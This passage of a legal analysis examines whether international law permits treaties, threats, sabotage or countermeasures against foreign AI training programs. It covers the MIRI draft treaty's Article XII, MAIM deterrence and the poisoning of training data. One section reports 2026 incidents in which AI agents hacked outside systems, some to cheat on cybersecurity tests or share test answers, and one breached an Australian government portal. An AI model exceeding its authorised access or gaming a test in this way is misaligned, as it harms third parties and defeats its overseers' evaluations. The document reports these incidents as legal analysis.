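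Other UN bodies offer wider participation but cannot authorize force. An essay published by the National University of Singapore defends the UN's new dialogue on AI governance because every country has a seat. According to Legal AF (2026), in *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE*, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5 on autonomous weapons in November 2026, but a Geneva conference on the subject that month ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of the next secretary-general critical. The choice could matter here partly because Article 99 of the Charter lets the secretary-general bring any threat to the Council's attention, even if no member wants to raise it.

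Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that AI companies' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. Binding limits would also allow a state that fears a foreign program to object when the program breaches them and to seek remedies well short of force.

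### The MIRI draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would create such limits. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and requires monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the upper limit, according to MIRI's *Summary*. States would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes.

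An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a closely matching text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article XII of both versions covers "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes.

Article XII assumes that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and concludes that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions". But even the last-window test requires an attacker who has decided to strike. All UN members together could agree to read Article 51 more broadly, but a smaller coalition cannot change its meaning for everyone else.

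A party may act when it has credible evidence that someone "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Imminence here refers to the start of forbidden work, whereas in the law of self-defense it refers to an attack. "Credible" suggests a lower standard of proof than the clear and convincing evidence a state should expect to need in court. The acting state judges the evidence itself and does not need the Executive Council's permission.

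The clause covers only activity *aimed* at superintelligence. A university that used an unregistered cluster of 20 chips to study proteins would break the agreement, but it should not become a target. A suspicious government would have to work out what the chips were for, which it could not learn from satellites.

Parties should attack only as a last resort, after trying measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that fears superintelligence will probably regard any large training run as time-sensitive, so this exception could apply in nearly every case. A party whose appeal to the Security Council fails may still attack.

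**Permitted means and limits.** The listed measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military action, which would cover the corrupted data, the wrecked equipment and the missile strike. Killing scientists is not listed. Parties may not use an action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory, and they must stop once the threat has gone. They must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", a standard that is looser than humanitarian law and could not replace it.

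The acting state must publicly state its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and what would make it stop. It may delay the statement until security permits, and need not include its evidence. Even so, this would be a large improvement on the secrecy around Stuxnet and Al Kibar, because the target would know how to end the attack and other governments could accept or reject the acting state's legal claim.

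The Executive Council reviews each action afterward. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions or require the offender to give up hardware. The book's version adds a report to a conference of all the parties. But the Executive Council works by consensus, so if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, American and Chinese officials would have to agree on whether the strike was justified. Each of the two countries would in effect hold a veto, as the five permanent members do on the Security Council.

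Parties to the treaty may also act against states that never joined. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and parties may still act against it afterward.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force implicit. They state it explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone understands the consequences. Doing so also let them attach conditions to the use of force. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Article XII invites war, since governments that feared extinction might attack anyway, without such conditions. But a published permission would also give a government political cover for an attack it might otherwise hesitate to launch.

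The cited precedents have very unequal legal value. The UN sanctions on Iran are an example of lawful collective action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran show only that states sometimes use force to stop weapons programs without the Security Council's clear approval.

### Can a state agree in advance to be attacked?

Under Article XII, parties agree not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the article's conditions, and not to treat it as aggression or as a justification for force. In effect, each party consents in advance to an attack on its own territory. States can consent to foreign military action, and the International Law Commission accepts that they can give consent in advance. Lawyers dispute whether earlier consent still counts when the current government objects.

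The best-known comparison is the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union has never used this power against a member's will. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and raised the possibility of invoking Article 4(h). Burundi's government said it would treat the troops as invaders, and the Union's heads of state declined to send them the following month.

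Supporters of advance consent can argue that the members knowingly gave up part of their sovereignty to protect people whom a future government might want to kill, and that this consent would be useless if a government could cancel it as soon as it began a massacre. Opponents can reply that the Charter forbids force against a government's present wishes, so the Union would still need the Security Council's approval. Article 53 of the Charter supports this objection because it requires such approval for enforcement action by regional organizations.

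Even if Article 4(h) is valid on its own, Article XII of the MIRI draft is harder to defend. The African Union's heads of state must decide together before anyone intervenes, and they act against crimes that international law already defines. Under the MIRI draft, one state could decide alone that another was pursuing superintelligence. Article XII is closer to the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus, which reserved the right of Britain, Greece and Turkey to act individually to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Cyprus denied that the treaty permitted force.

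Specific consent would be more convincing. A party might agree, for example, that inspectors could disable a named cluster after an independent panel found a violation. If the party then blocked the inspectors, it would clearly be breaking its promise, but it could still argue that the breach did not entitle anyone to bomb it.

### States outside the treaty

No form of consent by treaty can justify force against a state that never joined the treaty. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If 150 governments adopted the MIRI draft and India refused, an Indian training run above the draft's limit would not breach any obligation India had accepted. An attack on it would need another legal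 basis, such as genuine self-defense or Security Council authorization. India would also keep its right to defend itself, whatever the parties had promised one another.

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn from a treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, whereas a coalition's authority over a former member would come from the treaty that the member had left.

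Article 53 of the Vienna Convention poses a greater danger to the draft, because it voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. An agreement to bomb non-parties that have attacked nobody could well conflict with one such norm, the prohibition of aggression. Under the convention's Article 44, states cannot save such a treaty by removing the offending clause. The limits on training, the chip monitoring and the inspections could therefore all be void along with Article XII.

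A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading "necessary and proportionate" to allow only force that the Charter already permits. The treaty would then remain valid, but Article XII would give the parties almost no additional right to use force against non-parties. Even if no peremptory norm were involved, Article 103 of the Charter would still give members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any conflicting treaty.

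The drafters could avoid most of these problems by sending cases about non-parties to the Security Council. If the United States and China had both joined, two of the five states with vetoes would already be committed to stopping superintelligence. The Council could make the training limits binding on every UN member, as it did with its 2004 rules on weapons of mass destruction, and authorize force against a particular violator if sanctions failed. Russia, Britain or France could still veto either step.

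Neither superpower is close to making that commitment. Scher and colleagues, who republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

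## The legality of threatening to attack AI programs

No treaty limits training runs, but a government could try to stop them by threatening to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on such threats, at least implicitly, since a state that expects no interference has little reason to hold back. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force, so a government can break the law by threatening an attack even if it never carries one out.

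### What counts as a threat

The Charter does not define a threat. In 1963 the British lawyer Ian Brownlie defined it as a government's express or implied promise to use force if another state does not accept its demands, and lawyers still cite his definition. In 1991 the International Law Commission drafted a wider one, covering any measure that gives a government good reason to believe that another state is seriously considering aggression against it. The Commission set the idea aside in 1995 as too vague.

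In *‘All Options Are on the Table’* (2026), Cormier and Hood, who teach international law in Melbourne and Auckland, set out a test based on this material. A government must communicate an explicit or implicit promise of force to a specific target, and the promise must be credible. Credibility is fairly easy to show, because the government need only be able to carry out the threat and show some intention of doing so. Nobody has to prove that it would actually carry it out.

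Several things that resemble threats fail this test. A warning describes a danger that the speaker does not promise to cause. The United States would be giving a warning if it told China that a Chinese model might escape its developers' control. Owning missiles that could reach a data center is not enough to make a threat. A military exercise is normally practice, but a government can turn it into a threat by directing it at a rival. An independent inquiry into the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia looked for signs of this, such as suspicious timing, unusual scale and closeness to the other side's territory.

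Secret planning is not a threat either. As Marco Roscini explains in *Threats of Armed Force* (2007), a state that wants to coerce another must make sure the other knows its intentions. A classified Pentagon plan to bomb Chinese data centers would not by itself breach the ban on threats.

A think tank's proposal is public but does not commit a government. The CNAS report on AGI is therefore not an American threat against China, though it could become part of one if a president adopted its options as policy. Opinio Juris' *Threats of Force and Attribution* (2025) examines a harder case, Donald Trump's remarks about Greenland and Panama before he returned to office. It concludes that he was referring to military force but finds it unclear whether the remarks were entirely credible.

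### The 1996 rule on threats

The main authority on threats is the International Court of Justice's 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion. In paragraph 47, the Court held that if using force in a particular case would be illegal "for whatever reason", threatening to use it is also illegal. As examples, it said that a state may not threaten force to take territory, or to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A threat meant to make a rival abandon advanced AI research would be hard to distinguish from the second example.

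In paragraph 48, the Court addressed some states' argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. It accepted that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible, but held that the legality of the threat depends on the particular use the state has in mind. The threat is unlawful if that use would be aggressive, or if it would be defensive but would inevitably breach the requirement of necessity or proportionality. The Court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence as a whole.

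This reasoning leaves room for nuclear deterrence because nuclear states mostly threaten to retaliate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety acknowledge that their own proposal, MAIM, works differently. They write that it involves "preemption", and that states would disrupt AI projects they see as imminent threats, "not in response to an attack". To threaten this lawfully, a government needs a legal ground for striking first, and a rival's training run does not provide one.

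Researchers at RAND called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats are self-defense, not aggression, and that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They suggest that pursuing dominance could be considered an act of war. Even if they are right about which state upset the balance of power, that does not make training a model an armed attack.

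They also expect norms to adapt, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, the nuclear powers could describe deterrence as self-defense, so they did not need a new rule. According to the Court, no state claimed in 1996 that it could lawfully threaten force that would be illegal to use. Supporters of MAIM would have to persuade states either that such threats are lawful or that there is a right to preventive force.

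### Maneuvers near Nicaragua and an order to a drilling crew

Whether a state's conduct counts as an unlawful threat depends heavily on the message it sends. Between 1982 and 1985, the United States and Honduras held joint military maneuvers near Nicaragua's border, which Nicaragua said were part of a campaign to intimidate it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice was not satisfied that the maneuvers amounted to an unlawful threat in the circumstances. It barely explained why, though the United States was arming rebels against Nicaragua at the time. The decision is best read narrowly, as indicating that a large exercise does not become a threat just because it alarms neighboring states.

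A much smaller incident did amount to a threat. Guyana had licensed a Canadian company to look for oil in waters that Suriname also claimed. On the night of June 3, 2000, two Surinamese patrol boats approached the company's drilling rig. An officer radioed the crew to leave within 12 hours, or "the consequences will be yours", and they left. The rig's supervisor later testified that he had understood the warning to mean the navy would be free to use armed force. The officer said he had no instructions to use force and no suitable weapons for it.

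In *Guyana/Suriname*, decided in 2007, an arbitral tribunal found that Suriname's navy had made "an explicit threat that force might be used" when it ordered an oil rig to leave disputed waters. Suriname argued that it had only been enforcing its mining laws. The tribunal accepted that states may use force to enforce their laws at sea if it is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary, but thought this incident was closer to a threat of military action. It based that finding mainly on the testimony of the rig's supervisor and his area manager. Guyana won no compensation because it had not proved its losses.

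A government that threatened a data center could not rely on a later claim that it had been bluffing, because the tribunal in Guyana v. Suriname gave more weight to what the rig's crew reasonably understood than to what Suriname's navy intended. Private ownership of the data center would not help either, since the tribunal found that Suriname had breached the UN Charter by threatening a company's rig. The government would also have a weaker law-enforcement argument than Suriname did, because Suriname at least claimed the waters, while no government has police powers over a data center in another country.

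Iran made a far more explicit threat against an AI data center in April 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a video showing OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and said Iran would strike it if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quoted the phrase "complete and utter annihilation". The threat was credible because Iranian drones had hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf a month earlier. The OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded no attack on the campus by April 6.

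Iran's threat was lawful only if destroying the campus would have been lawful. Iran could claim a right to defend itself against American bombing, but the campus is in the United Arab Emirates, and destroying it would not obviously stop American aircraft from hitting power plants, so it looks more like punishment than defense. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* quoted a different condition, that Iran would retaliate if the United States "continues its threats". Under that version, Iran would have been using force in response to threats alone, which is even harder to justify.

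### Sadurska's case for tolerating threats

Some lawyers think that the Court was wrong to treat threats and force alike. *Threat of force (public international law)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarizes Romana Sadurska's 1988 argument that a threat is a "lesser international wrong" than force, and that an effective threat could be an "economical guarantee against open violence". A threat that makes a state back down avoids the deaths that an attack could cause.

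Iraq offers some support for Sadurska's view. In February 1998, as American and British forces prepared to bomb the country, Saddam Hussein agreed with UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan to open his presidential compounds to weapons inspectors. The Security Council endorsed the agreement within days. But a government whose threat has failed must attack or lose credibility, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December.

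Nikolas Stürchler's *The Threat of Force in International Law* supports the Court's approach. He explains that the drafters of the Charter meant "threat" and "force" to describe a single wrong. Governments have since argued for exceptions to the ban on force, such as humanitarian intervention, but he found no comparable claims that threats should be lawful. He attributes the neglect of the rule against threats partly to the Cold War. American leaders had concluded from the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler, that weakness invites aggression. Nuclear weapons then made each superpower's survival depend on threats.

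Stürchler also recognizes that threats appeal to governments because a successful one can change a wrongdoer's behavior without any deaths, and a failed one seems to show that diplomacy is exhausted. The second advantage would be dangerous in a dispute over AI, because a government could demand that a rival stop a training run, threaten to bomb the data center, and then cite the rival's refusal as proof that force was necessary. It would have tried only an ultimatum, which is a poor substitute for the peaceful means that self-defense requires.

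Francis Grimal, who also wrote a book on the subject, places threats between diplomacy and war and has examined when a state may use them in self-defense. If a state may lawfully answer an armed attack with force, it makes sense to let it threaten force first. This keeps much of what is attractive in Sadurska's argument without allowing threats against a state that has attacked nobody.

In practice, states tolerate threats that the text prohibits. Kleczkowska, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, observed in 2023 that states often threaten force but seldom complain about such threats, and asked whether the rule has fallen into disuse. Swaine (2025), in *Prohibiting Threats of Aggression*, notes that lawyers rank uses of force by seriousness, up to aggression, but do not rank threats. A vague hint and an ultimatum backed by an army can therefore breach the same rule, which may help explain why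 governments ignore many breaches. Their silence does not make those threats lawful, especially as governments still reaffirm the ban in treaties and UN resolutions.

Sadurska's argument supports reacting mildly to some threats better than it supports permitting them. It is weakest when the target has done nothing unlawful, as when a state trains a large model on its own territory.

### Three wordings of a policy on foreign AI

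Suppose a government wants to discourage foreign AI projects and is considering three statements. The most cautious is **"We reserve all options."** If an official says this about AI in general, it is probably not a threat, because it names no target and the options include lawful ones such as sanctions. But context can make the target and the means clear. Cormier and Hood think that a phrase such as "we will use all tools at our disposal" can be threatening.

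An American B-52 bomber flew over South Korea in 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test. The United States said the flight was a response to North Korea's provocation. Cormier and Hood consider it an unlawful threat, because the test was neither an armed attack nor evidence that one was imminent. The same reasoning would apply if a government said all options were open in response to a named rival's training run while moving bombers toward that rival's coast.

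Lawyers can disagree about whether such words are serious. In January 2026 President Trump told reporters that "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland", as Just Security recounted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Greenland Gambit Bolsters NATO Mission, Avoids Illegal War* argued that this was not a real threat under Article 2(4), partly because he had sent no aircraft carriers or landing forces toward the island. The absence of forces is relevant but not decisive, since the United States could have sent them later.

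The statement **"We will defend ourselves against any armed attack using AI"** is lawful because it threatens force only where Article 51 allows it. The Charter's rules apply whatever the weapon, so it does not matter that the attacker would use AI. The government would still have to avoid threatening an excessive response. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who directly attacked Russia would face "ominous consequences", and mentioned its nuclear weapons. Cormier and Hood judge this threat unlawful, even though it was conditional on an attack, because he implied a nuclear response to attacks that Russia could repel by other means.

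The government would also need to keep the ordinary meaning of "armed attack". If it announced that building superintelligence counts as an armed attack, it would turn a lawful promise into an unlawful threat.

**"We will destroy any training run above this size"** is the declared threat among the five hypothetical operations. It is unlawful because the government threatens force against a state that has not attacked anyone, to change what that state does on its own territory. The government's best defense is that a policy addressed to the whole world has no specific target. Cormier and Hood accept that general deterrence policies usually escape Article 2(4) for this reason, but they reject this defense for Putin, who spoke of "any potential aggressor" when everyone knew he meant NATO. Similarly, if only American and Chinese companies can afford a training run above the limit, China will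 know that an American threat is aimed at it.

Calling the training runs dangerous would not make a threat to attack them lawful, whether the concern is dominance or loss of control. Security Council authorization or a state's valid consent by treaty could, but only to the extent that it covered the force threatened. A government that fears loss of control could lawfully make a narrower threat to use necessary and proportionate force if a foreign AI system carries out an armed attack on it and the host government refuses to shut the system down. This would not stop anyone from training the system, but it would give the host a strong reason to keep it under control.

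### Threatening sabotage without force

A threat to corrupt a rival's training data is probably not a threat of force, because corrupting the data would probably not be a use of force. Article 2(4) does not ban threats of lesser wrongs. The rule against intervention might ban such a threat, however, because a government that publicly promises to spoil every training run above a certain size is demanding that rivals stay below that size, whereas secret sabotage makes no demand.

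The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which the International Court of Justice treats as evidence of customary law, condemns "attempted threats against the personality of the State" and against its political and economic elements. Publicizing the sabotage would make it more useful as a deterrent, but because the declaration covers threats, it would also make the sabotage easier to challenge as intervention. It would also give the victim evidence of who was responsible when a model failed.

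Wrecking power or cooling equipment probably counts as force, so a threat to do it breaches Article 2(4) even if the attack would use only code. If a government says only that it will "sabotage" a project, its rival can't tell whether it is threatening force. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "clearly communicated escalation ladders". If the government has published a ladder that ends in missile strikes, threatening the first step also implies that missiles may follow. A threat to stop selling chips is different, because cutting off sales is generally lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it.

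### How legality affects deterrence

A lawful threat can be easier to believe because military lawyers are less likely to object to carrying it out, and allies can offer bases and troops without joining a breach of the UN Charter. NATO's promise of mutual defense, for example, applies to an armed attack and cites Article 51. But a promise to respond to armed attacks deters only attacks. MAIM is meant to stop a rival from acquiring the capability, and the government would have to give up that aim to make its threat lawful.

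An unlawful threat may still work. NATO governments sent Ukraine weapons but not troops to fight, partly because they feared nuclear war, though it is impossible to say how much Putin's warning added to that fear. A government deciding whether to continue a training run will probably care more about whether an attack is likely than whether it would be legal.

The threat against training runs has another weakness as a deterrent. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND critics argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a rival by making it spend heavily on protection, and could push it toward less dangerous methods. That is plausible, but a government would be accepting the legal and diplomatic consequences of an unlawful threat in exchange for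 a delay.

They also defend some ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Such a cyberattack might well be an armed attack, so at least some response could be lawful. A government threatening to attack training runs would have a different reason to be vague, since the more clearly it states its limit, the harder it becomes to deny that it has made an unlawful threat. But if it doesn't state the limit, a rival won't know what to comply with.

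Weiner (2026), in *Threatening to Use Force Illegally*, argues that threats to violate humanitarian law bring "doubtful security benefits" and could weaken compliance with that law in actual wars. A government that threatened to destroy data centers regardless of who was inside would run this risk and also breach the UN Charter.

An unlawful threat could also undermine any agreement it produced. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that reluctant states can be "pressured through deterrence" into cooperating. But Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. If China accepted inspections because the United States had threatened to bomb its data centers, China could later argue that the whole treaty was never valid. Opinio Juris raises the same possibility for any treaty transferring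 Greenland to the United States.

This argument is hard to win. In 1972 Iceland suggested that it had made a fishing agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The following year the International Court of Justice accepted the principle but dismissed the charge as vague and unsupported by evidence. A public ultimatum about training runs would be much better evidence. The United States could reduce the danger by withdrawing the threat and then asking China to conclude the agreement again.

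Finally, if the United States threatened to destroy large Chinese training runs, China could make the same threat against American ones, and the United States would have no principled objection. China could also lawfully promise to defend its data centers against armed attack, and its allies could promise to help. It could not lawfully use force in response to the American threat unless an attack was imminent, but it would have a better legal case for making a deterrent threat than the United States had.

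## Countermeasures, the plea of necessity and retorsion

A government with no lawful ground for attacking a rival's AI program may still hope to slow it by covert sabotage that falls short of force. If Corn and Jensen are right that careful data poisoning can avoid breaching any rule, such poisoning needs no legal excuse. But many states think it violates the rival's sovereignty, and to answer them the government would have to argue that international law excuses the breach.

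The International Law Commission set out the accepted excuses for breaching international law in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Two of the excuses might cover sabotage. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, not involving force, that a state takes in response to another state's earlier breach. The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is its only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. A government can also choose retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as an export ban, which needs no excuse.

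### What a countermeasure requires

Under Articles 22 and 49 to 54, a state may take a countermeasure only against a state that has already breached an obligation toward it. The countermeasure must aim to make that state stop the breach and repair the harm, so a state may not use one to punish a rival or hold back a competitor. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The state taking it must end it once the other state complies.

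Tribunals judge proportionality by the importance of the rights at stake as well as by the money lost. In 1978 France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris. In response, the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted this harsher measure, partly because the United States was defending a principle that mattered to its air agreements with many other countries.

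By contrast, the International Court of Justice found a countermeasure by Czechoslovakia unlawful in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Czechoslovakia and Hungary were building a joint system of dams on the Danube under a 1977 treaty, but Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting much of the river through its own territory. The Court held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

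Corrupting a rival's training data is hard to reverse. Once the developers have trained a model on the bad data, they cannot recover the months of computing even if the state tells them which files to replace. A state that temporarily locked the developers out of a dataset and later restored their access would have a better case that its countermeasure was lawful. If two measures would work equally well, the state should choose the one it can undo.

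Countermeasures may not involve force. When Suriname's navy ordered an oil rig out of disputed waters, Suriname defended the order as a countermeasure against Guyana, but the tribunal rejected this because the order was a threat of force. Judge Bruno Simma of the International Court of Justice suggested in 2003 that a state could answer minor uses of force with limited force of its own. The Court has not adopted this idea, which would help a victim of sabotage more than a saboteur. The missile strike is certainly a use of force, so it cannot be a countermeasure, and neither can wrecking the equipment if that also counts as force.

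### Stolen technology and hacked networks

Training a powerful model breaches no general obligation, so a state that wants to justify sabotage as a countermeasure has to point to some other breach by its rival. American officials often accuse China of stealing technology, and Stokes thinks such theft would justify stealing AGI in return, but no settled rule forbids economic espionage as such. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by cyber means to help its companies, but this political promise was not legally binding. Trade agreements require governments to protect trade secrets, but members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to bring complaints about those rules to the organization before retaliating.

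Even if the original theft was unlawful, taking a model in return would be a poor countermeasure. It would not make China give anything back. It would also be nearly impossible to reverse, since the United States could return the files but its engineers would remember what they had learned.

Hostile cyber operations are a better ground for countermeasures. In 2024 American agencies said that hackers backed by the Chinese government had entered the networks of American power, water and transport operators and could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies backing the hackers. The United States could call this a violation of its sovereignty, but it would then have to accept a rule that it has avoided endorsing. A countermeasure does not have to concern the same subject as the breach, so in principle the United States could interfere with Chinese training data to make China withdraw from American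 power grids.

The United States would have to be acting to make China comply with its legal obligations, though. If China withdrew and repaired the harm, the United States would have to stop, even if China's AI program then advanced quickly. Mexico claimed that its tax on soft drinks containing corn syrup was a countermeasure against American breaches of a trade agreement. In 2007 arbitrators found that Mexico had not imposed the tax to make the United States comply, and rejected the defense. Documents showing that American officials wanted to delay China's next model would damage an American claim in the same way.

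The government also has to blame the right state. If it retaliates against China for an intrusion by Russian hackers, it has wronged China, and an honest mistake is no excuse. An AI company's acts count as its government's only if the government instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. Funding or praising the company does not make the government responsible for its acts.

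### The AI agents that broke into other people's systems

A government may still be at fault for failing to stop a private company from harming another country. Several incidents in 2026 show how this might apply to AI. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July ran on two of the company's models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the agents did so to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its model Claude hacking outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, and Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked other companies.

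On June 18 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. It was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that this is thought to be the first time an AI agent hacked a government system on its own. The agent saw data that was not yet public but no individual medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials learned of the breach almost three months later, and OpenAI apologized on September 29, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

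Hugging Face is the best-known victim but the weakest test of international law, because it is based in New York and the attack was largely by one American company on another. Germany and Australia have a clearer cross-border complaint. Nothing suggests that the American government directed the agents, so the break-ins were not its acts. It could still be responsible if it failed to take reasonable care to prevent them.

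States may not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for explosions that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. In its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, the court repeated that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. Lawyers call these duties of due diligence, meaning that a government that takes reasonable precautions has met them even if harm follows.

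Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Germany said in 2021 that it does. Britain and Israel have doubted that states have accepted a binding rule, and the United States has not endorsed one. Australia has said that a state aware of a harmful operation from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it. Australia's complaint about the portal would therefore rest on a principle that its closest intelligence partners do not clearly accept.

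Even under the German view, the United States probably did not breach its duty of due diligence in May or June. No public evidence shows that American officials knew what the agents were doing, and the damage was small. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. That assumption can defeat a criminal case, but it matters much less here because due diligence depends on what the government knew and did.

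Another incident of this kind would be harder to excuse because it would now be foreseeable. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report only very serious incidents, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the break-ins, according to *Media Monitor*. A government that leaves this gap in its reporting rules after several warnings can hardly plead ignorance. In a 2010 judgment about a pulp mill on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them with some vigilance.

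American authorities did react to the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. In November the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A nonprofit's lawsuit alleges that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). These cases help the United States show that it is enforcing its laws. Nguyen and colleagues object that talk of "rogue" agents hides decisions by managers, and it could also hide a government's decision not to regulate.

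None of this would have done much to justify sabotage by Australia. The intrusion was over, the company had apologized, and corrupting OpenAI's training data would have been far out of proportion to the breach of a spending portal. The case would be stronger if a laboratory's AI agents kept breaking into a neighboring state's hospital systems and the host government ignored repeated warnings. The neighboring state could then plausibly justify interrupting the laboratory's work until the host government acted.

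### Breaching the duty before any harm occurs

Sabotage meant to prevent a disaster happens before the disaster, when there may be no injury to respond to. Environmental law may offer a way around this, because failing to assess a risk can itself be a breach. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had wronged Nicaragua by building a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental risk, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm.

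The best argument for a countermeasure in the loss-of-control setting is that a rival breaches its duty as soon as it lets a laboratory train a dangerous model without a serious safety assessment. This argument depends on extending a rule about rivers and pollution to software, which states have not agreed to do. Even if they did, the countermeasure would have to aim at getting the assessment done, and secretly ruining the model would not achieve that.

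The analogy does not help in the dominance setting, because a laboratory that keeps firm control of its model and gives its government a military advantage has not failed to prevent an accident.

### Notice, secrecy and allies

Before taking a countermeasure, a state must call on the other state to stop its breach, give notice of what it plans, and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets before the other state can move them. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, went further in 2018, arguing that a state need not always give notice before responding to a cyber intrusion, because notice could reveal sensitive capabilities.

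Wright's concern is reasonable, since a warning would let a rival check its datasets and lock the saboteur out. But even under a wider exception for secrecy, a countermeasure is supposed to persuade a government to change its conduct, and a government that thinks its engineers made a mistake has no reason to do so. The saboteur could keep its methods secret, but it would have to tell the rival that the interference was deliberate and what would end it.

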